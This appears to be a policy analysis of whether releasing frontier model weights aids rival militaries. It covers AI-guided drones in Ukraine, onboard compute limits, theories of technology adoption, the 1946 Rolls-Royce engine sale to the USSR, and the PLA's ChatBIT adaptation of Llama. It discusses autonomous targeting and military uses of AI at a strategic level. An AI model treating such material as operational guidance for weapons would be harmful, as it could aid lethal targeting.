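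Navigation is hard because both sides jam satellite positioning and the operator's radio link. Some drones compare the view below with stored satellite maps, while others estimate their movement from how the camera image shifts between frames. The American firm Skydio raised the height at which its drones can navigate without satellites from 30 to 300 metres, partly by improving traditional geometric methods. For the final approach, the pilot marks a target on the screen and hands over control. One algorithm then tracks the target while another flies the drone. Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that has locked on from farther out can fly through the jamming.

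Coordinating many vehicles is the least developed job. In a true swarm, drones would share sensor data and divide the targets among themselves. CSIS found only small-scale experiments and said swarms still need better algorithms, better communication protocols and faster decision-making. A large language model is poorly suited to most of this, because the drones need to exchange short messages quickly over bad radio links.

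Mission planning, by contrast, involves the kind of work that frontier models do well. One operator of the Lyutyi, a long-range Ukrainian strike drone, receives a 15- to 20-page plan for each mission, which sets out the flight minute by minute and covers air defences, satellite images and radar data. The route of such a drone usually has more than 1,000 waypoints. Analysts and intelligence officers prepare all this before launch by reading, comparing and writing.

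### What fits on a drone

Simple arithmetic explains much of this division of labour. To run a model, a computer must hold its weights, also called parameters, in memory:

memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Moonshot AI's technical description, *Kimi K3*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The company stores each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, so the weights need about 1.4 terabytes of memory. The computer needs some more memory for its calculations.

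The German firm Quantum Systems equips its Vector reconnaissance drone with Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a good drone computer that comes with 4 to 64 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 needs about 22 times as much memory as the largest version has, and most attack drones carry far cheaper computers.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at half a byte each | Smallest realistic home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-reading part of Kimi K3 | 401 million | 0.2 GB | A cheap drone computer |
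| Small language model | 10 billion | 5 GB | A good drone computer |
| Large language model | 100 billion | 50 GB | A vehicle or command post |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | A data-centre server |

A computer running Kimi K3 has to keep the whole model within reach, even though the model uses only 104 billion of its parameters at a time, which would take 52 gigabytes. The model consists largely of 896 "experts", blocks of weights of which it uses 16 for each token it processes, and the selection changes from token to token. If a drone stored the experts on a drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second, loading a fresh 52 gigabytes would take about ten seconds. Reusing some experts would shorten this, but in ten seconds a truck at 64 km/h travels nearly 180 metres, and a useful answer takes many tokens.

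The better objection is that a large model can help make a small one. People have to label thousands of pictures to train a recognition model, and the Ukrainian ministry relied on volunteers and private firms for this because it lacked the staff. A frontier model that reads images could do some of the labelling. It could also write the drone's software or serve as the teacher in distillation. A rival could therefore benefit from published frontier weights without putting them on a drone. The benefit is hard to estimate, though, because rivals already have smaller published models that can do much of the same work.

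A drone must handle recognition, navigation and the final approach on board, because jamming can cut its link. A data centre can handle planning, reading intelligence and choosing which area to search, since those jobs finish before launch or can wait until the link returns. An army might also put a medium-sized model in a vehicle near the front. The model would depend less on long-distance radio links, but it would need power and the vehicle would be a worthwhile target.

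### Drones that home in by themselves

Ukraine already uses published model weights in combat, but they come from small models. According to Breaking Defense (2025), it retrained publicly available AI models on its own footage from the front and put them on a variety of drones. Its engineers also use free software for computer vision and automatic flight. This saves money, which matters because most of the drones don't return.

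The best-known evidence of what these models achieve comes from first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that small, cheap ones usually succeed on only 10 to 15 per cent of missions, and that even highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 per cent. CSIS puts the success rate with autonomous guidance at 70 to 80 per cent.

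If each drone hits its target with probability p, an army needs on average 1/p drones per hit. That is seven to ten drones at the lower success rates and about 1.3 at 75 per cent, which fits the report's finding that units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial, and the manufacturers have a product to sell. Landing within a reasonable distance counts as a "hit," so a drone may hit a tank without destroying it. The threefold or fourfold gain is over ordinary missions, and the gain over the best pilots is only about 1.5 to 2.5 times. That is still a large effect for a $50 to $100 module.

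In September 2026, the Ukrainian defence ministry and Brave1, a government defence-technology cluster, ran a more controlled test of seven companies' systems. According to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and strike it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting the target twice in at most three attempts.

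A system passes if it hits at least twice in three attempts. If its hit probability is p, its chance of passing is 3p² − 2p³, which is 50 per cent at p = 0.5, 78 per cent at p = 0.7 and 90 per cent at p = 0.8. Six passes out of seven is therefore roughly what one would expect from systems that hit about three times in four, in line with the earlier interviews. However, seven companies are a small sample, and results on a test range may not hold at the front.

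The ministry also announced that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Without the starting number, we can infer little from this about how common such hits are. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year, so the starting number may have been low. The industry has grown. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI drones by September 2026. Interceptor drones that hunt Russia's long-range attack drones increasingly use the same kind of guidance. The operator marks the target, and the interceptor flies the rest of the way alone, even through bad weather or jamming, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*.

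Most of these weapons are semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, because a person picks the target. CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons in the war in early 2025, but that may already be out of date. In May 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reported that Ukraine's Hornet drones can find and track targets by themselves once launched towards an area. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, said that Ukraine can send hundreds of them to areas over 100 miles away, and that their makers trained the system on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. If nobody approves the individual target, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon, and it evidently doesn't need a frontier model.

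Russia has similar drones. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a strike drone that can search for and select targets by itself and carries a Chinese-made computer built around a Jetson Orin. Both sides have reportedly used published image-recognition models, though the Ukrainian case is much better documented.

The software still has clear limits. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says that AI on a drone compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. Another expert expected operators to remain in the medium term, because an error during a long autonomous flight could turn the drone against friendly troops or civilians. Remote control also accounts for more of the spectacular footage than AI does. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures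 a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that Ukraine first took a position without infantry in 2026, but that people remotely controlled the ground robots in a comparable operation in December 2024.

The second premise is right about drones in one sense. CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms encrypt the software on board because the enemy can copy a captured drone's hardware within weeks but needs much longer to reproduce good software. The weights of a small model trained on recent combat footage are worth keeping secret, but they are very different from the weights that Moonshot AI or Meta publishes. Their value comes from the footage, which the armed forces collected and which becomes less useful as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys.

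### A large model giving orders

Some companies are trying to put a large model in charge of smaller ones. Scout AI, a start-up in Sunnyvale, California, with money from Booz Allen's venture fund, publicised a live demonstration of this in 2026. As TechSpot describes it, a model with more than 100 billion parameters turned a person's command into a plan, then passed tasks to models of around 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and the drones it carried. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck without a human stepping in. The company reportedly built the large model from an openly available one that it has not named.

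The company ran this demonstration itself, against a truck that could not shoot back, so it is weak evidence about combat. But it shows that the division of labour in the table above is practical, since models of 10 billion parameters fit on good drone computers. The large model also did most of its work at the start, when losing the radio link does the least harm.

The argument about releasing weights depends mostly on how large the planner must be. Kimi K3 has up to 28 times as many parameters as a 100-billion-parameter model. If the smaller model can already turn an order into tasks for a few vehicles, a foreign army doesn't need the best American weights to do the same. It might need better weights to direct hundreds of vehicles against an enemy who adapts, but nobody has publicly demonstrated that.

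### Have drones changed war?

All of this assumes that drones matter a great deal, which some scholars dispute. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) studied the wars in Libya and Syria and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. They rejected three popular claims: that drones favour the attacker, help weak states against strong ones, and do away with close combat.

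They attribute this to what they call a hider-finder competition. Since the 1960s, radar and missiles have made the air so deadly that aircraft and air defences survive only by staying hidden while they look for the enemy. The same is true of drones. They do well when skilled people use them together with jammers, artillery and other aircraft, and badly when they fly alone against competent defences.

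Azerbaijan used drones well in Nagorno-Karabakh, but its victory, often credited to them, had other causes too. It was spending about three times as much on defence as Armenia, and Turkey supplied it with drones, jammers and skilled troops. Armenia moved soldiers in the open in daylight without air cover. When Armenia brought in better jammers and air defences, the Azerbaijani drones lost much of their advantage, but too late to change the outcome. Fog kept drones out of the decisive battle, for the city of Shusha, where about 400 Azerbaijani special forces fought with rockets and anti-tank weapons after marching for five days through forests and ravines.

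In *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022), Calcara and colleagues argued that drone enthusiasts still paid too little attention to how vulnerable large drones were. They studied expensive, high-flying drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, so their conclusions don't necessarily apply to the small quadcopters now widely used in Ukraine. They made the argument five months into the war, before small attack drones were used in large numbers.

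Those small drones have since become far more important. According to *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), they cause up to 70 per cent of casualties in some parts of the front. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) credits Ukraine with driving a change in the doctrine of modern warfare. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* argues that the main change is that cheap drones let an army find and strike targets in great numbers, and that the debate over whether drones help attackers or defenders misses this.

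Sceptics accept the numbers but deny that drones have revolutionised warfare. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, concluded that drones would not determine who wins the war. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, sees a tactical revolution but doubts that drones will stay dominant, because countermeasures are developing quickly. A commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares drones with gunpowder, machine guns and tanks, which people also expected to make earlier forms of military power obsolete. The gunpowder comparison is weak, since gunpowder did eventually make armoured knights and castle walls obsolete.

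Much of the debate about drones is over the word "revolution". *The drone revolution?* follows Calcara and colleagues in dividing analysts into believers and sceptics, but notes that this division leaves little room for combining their views, and calls for theories that pay more attention to politics. It is more useful here to ask what makes one side's drones better than the other's, and recent evidence points mostly to factors other than AI.

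The number of drones is the clearest example. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that President Zelensky wants to raise the number of long-range drones Ukraine sends at Russia from more than 300 a day to 1,000. Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons in 2027, according to Zelensky's description of internal Russian documents. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine shoots down 55 per cent of the jet drones. At that rate, 45 of every 100 get through, and Russia can double that number by sending 200 if Ukraine doesn't shoot down a larger share.

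If a better model raised the success rate of a self-guiding drone from 75 to 85 per cent, an army would get about 13 per cent more hits, the same as it would get by buying 13 per cent more drones. Even a flawless model would add only a third more hits to the 75 per cent rate. Adding a small, cheap model to a drone with no AI guidance multiplies its hits several times, which leaves little for a better model to gain in the final approach.

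Resistance to jamming also helps weapons that don't use language models. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers credit this year's improvement in the bombs' accuracy to modernised satellite equipment.

However, the hit-rate calculation leaves out what a better model might do besides hit the same targets more often. It might find hidden vehicles that today's software misses, or tell a real gun from an inflatable one, which would give finders a temporary advantage over hiders. Mandle (2025) considers drones an evolution so far, but suggests that their revolutionary potential may depend on full autonomy. If full autonomy requires judgement about unfamiliar situations, larger models would have an advantage over small recognition networks. The computer on the drone would then be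 the limit, though it would become less restrictive as chips improve.

### Where frontier capability would matter

Frontier models are most likely to matter in command. Armies in Ukraine collect far more information than their staffs can read. Griselda, a Ukrainian system that transcribes intercepted Russian calls and picks out names, places and equipment, cuts the human labour by 99 per cent, according to its founder. Its output goes to the digital map that Ukrainian commanders use, and drone crews check the reported positions. A frontier model could probably connect more of this information and draft orders from it. The gain would be large if staff work is what slows an army down, but small if the army is short of shells or trained pilots. The army would also need enough servers to run the model for many units at once, and links to headquarters that survive jamming.

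Jamming matters much less for planning, which happens before launch. If a model could plan a long-range strike in ten minutes instead of the day it takes a team of analysts, an army could plan many more strikes and base each one on the latest positions of enemy radars. This would suit Ukraine, which wants 1,000 long-range drones a day, each of which needs a route. But the model would need the military intelligence that goes into such a plan, and if it invented a gap in the air defences, a planner who relied on it would lose the drones.

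Weapon design could matter more in the long run. Moonshot AI advertises that Kimi K3 can work through long engineering sessions, including computer-aided design and chip design. The test results it publishes cover coding, office work, research and image understanding, but not weapons. Still, a model that speeds up engineering in general would also help a weapons laboratory. The difference between a frontier model and last year's published one might matter here, because design problems are open-ended and the laboratory can use computers as large as it can afford.

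But drone developers often lack combat experience and data rather than design talent. Skydio's first drone in Ukraine followed American military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces rarely faced jamming. It did badly against Russian jamming, and the company's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing its successor. The makers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones by their sound, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone to retrain their model. Better engineering software would not shorten that week much. Russia can combine downloaded weights with its own combat data, while the PLA, which last fought a major war in 1979, has much less of it.

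## What else does a rival need once it has the weights?

A foreign army that downloads a published model has the same file as the company that trained it. Before the model adds to its fighting power, the army has to buy servers, connect the model to maps and radio intercepts, decide what it may do without human approval, and teach officers when to trust it. The time this takes is called the adoption lag. Scholars have studied such lags in the histories of aircraft carriers, fighter jets and electric power, and they disagree about what makes them long.

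### Money and reorganisation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, explains the lag by what he calls adoption capacity. Adopting a new way of fighting costs money, though less if civilian firms already make the underlying technology. It also forces an armed service to reorganise, which is hardest when the innovation changes what the service regards as its main job or threatens the officers who run it.

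The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to spot for their guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realized that a carrier could serve as a floating airfield and strike on its own. Knowing this was not enough for navies that adopted carriers later. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier operations and failed.

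Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He wrote that training an advanced algorithm takes expensive hardware, but running the finished one takes far less, and that software spreads more easily than ships or tanks. A company that publishes weights therefore spares every army the cost of training, but each army must still reorganise itself. Horowitz expected AI to be easier to adopt for jobs that leave the hierarchy alone, such as sorting drone footage, which the Pentagon's Project Maven was automating. Where AI threatens somebody's position, he expected resistance. He blamed such resistance for the American military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier on its own.

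If he is right, many armies would soon hold the same model but few would gain much from it, possibly not including the publisher's own. Horowitz warned that the United States could end up like the Royal Navy. In his later essay *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he still expects AI's general usefulness to limit the advantage of being first in most applications.

### Why stolen blueprints disappoint

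Other countries have obtained a great deal of American military technology through espionage and trade, yet few of their weapons match the American originals. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) attributes this to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s, and any of them can interfere with others. Making the parts work together takes tacit knowledge, which engineers gain from experience and cannot fully write down. An imitator also needs what the article calls absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, test sites, machine tools and skilled workers to use what it learns.

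Two examples show that a design may be worth little by itself. A spy ring told the Soviet Union how the U.S. Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Japan based its F-2 fighter on the American F-16 after decades of working with American firms, and paid at least twice as much for an aircraft that was no better.

Chinese jet engines were Andrea and Mauro Gilli's most striking case. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli said that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. China has since put its own engines in its J-20 stealth fighters, so the difficulty delayed its engine program by years but did not stop it.

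This theory's implications depend on what a rival does with the published weights. The rival needs almost none of the developer's tacit knowledge to run the model. To build the model into a weapon, it has to make the software work with sensors, radios and flight controls designed for another purpose, and the Gillis' account applies in full to that work. To train the next model, it would need what the developer's staff know about training but have not published.

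### Data and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay describe machine learning as a way of making predictions, meaning that it works out missing information from the information at hand. Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, summarises their scheme as dividing a decision into four parts: data about the situation, a prediction, a judgment about the best course given one's goals and values, and an action. Machine learning has made prediction easy, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable.

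Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, warn that an army at war may have neither good data nor clear aims. An online shop can learn from millions of past purchases and knows that it wants to sell more, while an artillery commander has a few doubtful reports, an enemy who wants to mislead him and conflicting aims. Suppose a model reads intercepted calls and estimates an 80 per cent chance that a rocket launcher is parked beside a certain school. The weights alone would not reveal whether the enemy staged the calls, and somebody would still have to decide whether to fire.

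According to the abstract reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), armies that adopt AI will probably become more complicated organisations, and enemies will probably attack their data and judgment. Public weights would make such attacks easier. The publishing state would have the same model as the rival army, so its engineers could search their own copy for inputs that fool the model long before any war. The rival could retrain its copy in secret, but some of the weaknesses would probably survive.

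Goldfarb and Lindsay's article appeared before ChatGPT, when most military machine learning sorted images or made forecasts. Current models can draft plans and produce arguments for one option over another, which is much closer to judgment, so the boundary between what software can do and what people must do has moved. The article's discussion of data holds up better. A downloaded model has no access to an army's secret reports until the army supplies them, and those reports may be wrong.

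### The slow spread of electricity

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) dispute the idea that a widely useful technology evens out differences between armies. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and depends on other inventions. They compare it to electricity. Industry got its first dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor, which required new machine tools and a new plant layout.

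Militaries also took decades to adopt electricity. The French used searchlights against the Prussians besieging Paris in the war of 1870–71, and by 1914 about half the ships in the British battle fleet could fire all their guns together from a central electric trigger. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in 1904, during its war with Japan, but had too little electrical industry to use electricity throughout its forces. Ding and Dafoe calculate that Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity generation per person until 1930.

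In "Engines of Power", Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. They acknowledge that Horowitz described a narrowing of the gap between militaries as only one of two possible outcomes, so their disagreement with him is narrower than it sounds.

Releasing weights gives away a military advantage only if rivals can use them and would not soon have had a comparable model anyway. If Ding and Dafoe are right, these two conditions are hard to meet together, because the rivals best able to use published weights are those with a large AI industry, and they are also the most likely to train a comparable model. China fits that description. North Korea has no comparable model, but it also lacks a large AI industry.

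The timescale of electrification probably doesn't carry over to AI. Every country that wanted electric power had to build generators and string wires, whereas a headquarters that wants a language model usually already has computers and networks. Electrification is also only one case, however well it fits. The lesson about factory layout does carry over, because officers who merely add a model to their existing paperwork may gain as little as the mill owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old layout.

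### Fifty-five jet engines

Britain's sale of jet engines to the Soviet Union is a useful test of these theories because a leading company sold a rival state some of its best technology for commercial reasons, and the results were visible within a few years. In the spring of 1946, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Moscow unexpectedly ordered 20 Rolls-Royce engines of two types, the Derwent and the Nene, which was the most powerful jet engine of its time. Prime Minister Clement Attlee's government was deep in debt and wanted Soviet timber. The Air Ministry was not worried, and Rolls-Royce was confident that it would stay "several steps ahead" of any customer. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin exclaimed "How mad we are!" at one meeting and warned that the Soviets might be making copies in as little as three to five years.

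Accounts differ on how many engines Britain sold the Soviet Union. The minister of supply told Parliament that the Soviets bought 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents in 1947, according to Hansard (1951). A British embassy spokesman also gave a total of 55 in a press report, *Attack On Britain By U.S. Senator*. A junior minister in the next government said 35 Nenes and 30 Derwents were sold between 1946 and 1948, as Flight International reported. The figure of 55 has better support, but the difference hardly matters, because engineers need only a few engines to copy a design.

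Soviet engineers comfortably beat Bevin's forecast. Smithsonian magazine says they were installing exact copies of the Nene in the new MiG-15 fighter 18 months after the first shipment. The prototype must have used an imported engine, because it flew on 30 December 1947, too early for the copies, although the magazine says the first MiG-15s had them. By October 1949 the fighter was in Soviet squadrons and factories were making the engine in large numbers. When the Korean War began in June 1950, there were hundreds of MiG-15s, and factories were building over 200 more a month.

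When the MiG-15 appeared in the Far East, it outclassed every American aircraft there. It was 100 miles an hour faster in level flight than the F-80C, and only the newer F-86 could match it. American pilots still shot down more aircraft than they lost, and Smithsonian magazine suggests that better training and command may explain why.

The Soviet Union already had aircraft designers, factories and practice in copying, but it lacked a powerful, reliable engine. After 1945 it had copied two German jet engines, which were advanced but wore out quickly. It had also taken apart three American B-29 bombers that landed in Siberia in 1944 and reproduced them within three years. Even so, the Derwent was hard to copy. Its turbine used a British alloy that resisted both heat and slow stretching under load. The substitute that Soviet metallurgists found withstood the heat but not the stretching, and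 the combustion chambers of early copies cracked.

British ministers later estimated that Britain had been about five years ahead in 1946 and that the sale had cut that lead by about two years. They belonged to the Conservative government that had replaced Attlee's, so they had a motive to make the sale look bad, but the estimate is plausible. It implies that without the sale, the MiG-15 or something like it would have reached Soviet squadrons around October 1951, more than a year into the war. Smithsonian magazine goes further and says that the fighter would never have had a realistic chance of air superiority over Korea without the British engine. But the same article ends with an example of what the Soviets could build by themselves. In May 1954 they flew new bombers over Moscow whose engines, of a more efficient type than the Nene, appeared to be far more powerful than the best ones Britain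 was fitting to its airliners.

Rolls-Royce was right that it had better engines coming, but they were still in development when the Soviet Union put the ones it had bought to use. The MiGs over Korea met the aircraft that United Nations forces had at the time, and many of those were older designs.

### Copying a file

Model weights are far easier to copy than a jet engine, because a downloader gets an exact copy in hours or days and doesn't have to work out how to make the materials. According to an appendix to a National Academies study of export controls, the critical technology in jet engines lies in the design, materials and manufacturing processes rather than in the finished product. Someone who only wants to use an AI model can work from the finished weights without knowing how they were produced.

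The same difference limits how far the Gillis' theory applies. A commentary in War on the Rocks quotes the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors on tacit knowledge: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Weights are entirely written down, as numbers. What the developer's engineers knew about choosing data and keeping a training run stable has already shaped those numbers, so the downloader benefits from that knowledge without having to learn it.

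But the Soviets learned how to build engines. They raised the Nene's thrust by about a fifth, and in 1951 the head of the U.S. Air Force told a secret Senate hearing that their version was better than any jet engine America had. A rival that downloads a model can improve it for its own tasks by training it further, but it doesn't learn much about how to make the next one, so it may have to wait for another release.

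The sale also gave Moscow the one part missing from an otherwise complete fighter. Published weights would help a rival in the same way if it had the servers, combat data, trained staff and weapons and lacked only a good model. Such a state is hard to name. Russia has the combat data but a weak AI industry, while China has the industry and good models of its own but little combat data.

### Agents that supply the missing skill

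All four theories treat skill as something that people acquire slowly, but a capable model may provide some of it. An agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, can write the software that connects an old radar to a new map, explain a manual to a recruit, or clean a badly kept database. Earlier technologies such as the electric motor could not help people adopt them in this way, so history provides little evidence about this possibility.

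How much time an agent saves depends on how much of the adoption lag is work of this kind. If a share *s* of the lag is work that an agent can do, and the agent makes that work *k* times faster, then

new lag = old lag × (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose an army needs three years to field a planning system, and a third of that time goes on programming and instruction. An agent that does this part ten times faster cuts the total to about 25 months. Even an infinitely fast agent could not cut it below 24, because the other two years go on field exercises, purchasing, security clearances and disputes over who may approve what. If programming takes up 80 per cent of the time instead, as it might for a team of military hackers, the same tenfold speedup cuts three years to about ten months.

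Agents might therefore greatly shorten the lag for work done entirely on computers, but only modestly for other work. They would help least with data and judgment, the two things Goldfarb and Lindsay identify as scarce. An agent can label footage but cannot film a battle that has not taken place, and it cannot decide which risks a government is willing to run. Agents would also help less advanced armies more than advanced ones, since a state that already has thousands of good programmers gains less from artificial ones. The extra skill therefore matters less for China than it would for Iran or North Korea.

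### Servers for ten thousand copies

Horowitz could reasonably write in 2018 that a finished algorithm needs little computing power. The largest models of 2026 still need far less to run than to train, but an army that wants to run many copies at once needs a data centre, however skilled its people are.

Kimi K3's weights fill about 1,400 gigabytes. Ten of Nvidia's H200s, American data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, would hold them, but every running copy also needs memory for the documents it is working on. We therefore assume two standard servers with eight chips each, or 2,256 gigabytes in all.

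The model uses 104 billion parameters for each token it produces, at about two arithmetic operations apiece, which makes 208 billion operations. Sixteen H200s can perform roughly 32 quadrillion simple operations a second. In theory they could therefore produce

32,000,000 billion ÷ 208 billion ≈ 154,000 tokens a second.

Real systems fall far short of the theoretical rate because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and agents must read long inputs before they write anything. If two servers produce 5,000 tokens a second, about 3 per cent of the theoretical rate, they can run 100 copies that each write 50 tokens a second, much faster than a person reads. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts, not counting cooling.

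| Use | Copies at once | Chips | Servers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large headquarters | 100 | 16 | 2 | 20 kW |
| 1,000 units with ten copies each | 10,000 | 1,600 | 200 | 2 MW |
| A million digital staff officers | 1 million | 160,000 | 20,000 | 200 MW |
| A billion automated researchers | 1 billion | 160 million | 20 million | 200 GW |

The assumed speed is the least certain number here. If the servers run at only 1,500 tokens a second, the chip and power figures more than triple, and if they run at 15,000, the figures fall by two thirds. Neither error would change which rows are affordable. At an assumed $300,000 each, the 200 servers in the second row would cost $60 million, less than one F-35 fighter. An army could also use a smaller model of 100 billion parameters, which would fit on a single chip.

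The last row corresponds to the scale of Aschenbrenner's billions of automated scientists, which would need about four times as much electricity as Britain uses at its winter peak. Weights alone would not give any rival a programme of that size, though more efficient models and chips would reduce the electricity needed.

### China's chips

Amodei's claim that China cannot overtake the American frontier without advanced chips is about making models. It leaves open whether a chip shortage would also stop the PLA from using a model that someone else had made.

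China does not publish how many AI chips it makes or owns, but even a low estimate would be enough to run the 10,000 copies in the table. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker, could produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. If each does half the work of an H200, the 10,000 copies would need 3,200 chips, under 2 per cent of one year's output. The whole output could run about 600,000 copies. Kessler's figure is more than a year old, and it leaves out other Chinese makers and the American chips that Chinese firms already had.

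The Cipher Brief, an American publication on national security, reported that by mid-2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none because Beijing was steering its companies towards domestic chips. A government facing a crippling shortage would probably have let its companies buy the H200s. But Beijing may have accepted a painful shortage for a few years to build up its own industry, so this is only weak evidence that China has enough chips.

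Export controls have more effect on other uses of chips. Training a frontier model uses a huge number of chips for months, and Chinese companies also need chips to serve their customers and run experiments. Running a million copies would take about 320,000 Huawei chips, which on Kessler's figure is the company's entire output for more than a year and a half. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that export controls can buy time but no longer determine who leads in AI. Publishing an American frontier model would weaken the controls further, because China would get a trained model without using any of its own chips to train it.

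## Have rival armed forces used published weights?

Most of the public evidence concerns China, because the PLA advertises many of its purchases online and its researchers publish papers and file patents. In 2024 some of those researchers were adapting Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta publishes. Since early 2025 PLA buyers have mostly asked for Chinese models.

These documents differ in how much they prove. A research paper is evidence that its authors tried something, usually on test questions they chose. A patent application is weaker evidence, because an inventor can file one for a system nobody has built. A tender, or public request for bids, suggests that a unit wants a system and has money for it. A demonstration suggests that the system worked at least once, under conditions the seller chose. Only routine use by ordinary units, or use in an operation, would settle whether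 an army has gained fighting power from the weights.

### ChatBIT

The best-documented case of an army's researchers adapting a rival country's language model is ChatBIT, which Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. In a June 2024 paper, six researchers, some of them at institutes of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described how they built it by further training a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and to answer officers' questions.

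Accounts differ on which version of Llama ChatBIT was built on. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date it to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, names Llama-13B as the starting point, which also fits the first version. Meta offered that version only to researchers who applied for it, but somebody leaked the weights within days. ChatBIT's developers may therefore have used leaked weights rather than weights Meta had published.

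Adapting a model this way is cheap. Cheung describes a common technique called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A typical block of weights in a 13-billion-parameter Llama is a square table with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. The technique adds the product of two thin tables. If each is 16 numbers wide, the researchers have to train only

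2 × 5,120 × 16 = 163,840 numbers,

which is less than 1 per cent of the original table. A university laboratory can afford that.

In the researchers' tests, ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. It also correctly described the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna described incorrectly. But a model trained on military dialogue will tend to use the same phrases as a military reference answer, whether or not its answers are more accurate, so these scores are a poor measure of how well it would do intelligence work.

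Some coverage greatly overstated the result. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* put ChatBIT at around 90 per cent of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4. That figure describes Vicuna, and Cheung qualifies it with "allegedly". ChatBIT beat Vicuna at matching phrases, but that doesn't show it performs close to GPT-4.

Nobody outside the project has confirmed the results. Pomfret and Pang could not establish what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not specify whether any unit was using it. Cheung nevertheless concludes that such adaptations "are improving the country's national defense capabilities", which is more than a research paper can support with a test its researchers devised themselves. The researchers were more careful, writing that current language models invent too much to be suitable for direct use on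 public intelligence sources, according to Haver (2025) in *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the American security company Recorded Future.

### Meta's reply

Meta's licence forbade military use and espionage. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", but Meta had no practical way to enforce the policy.

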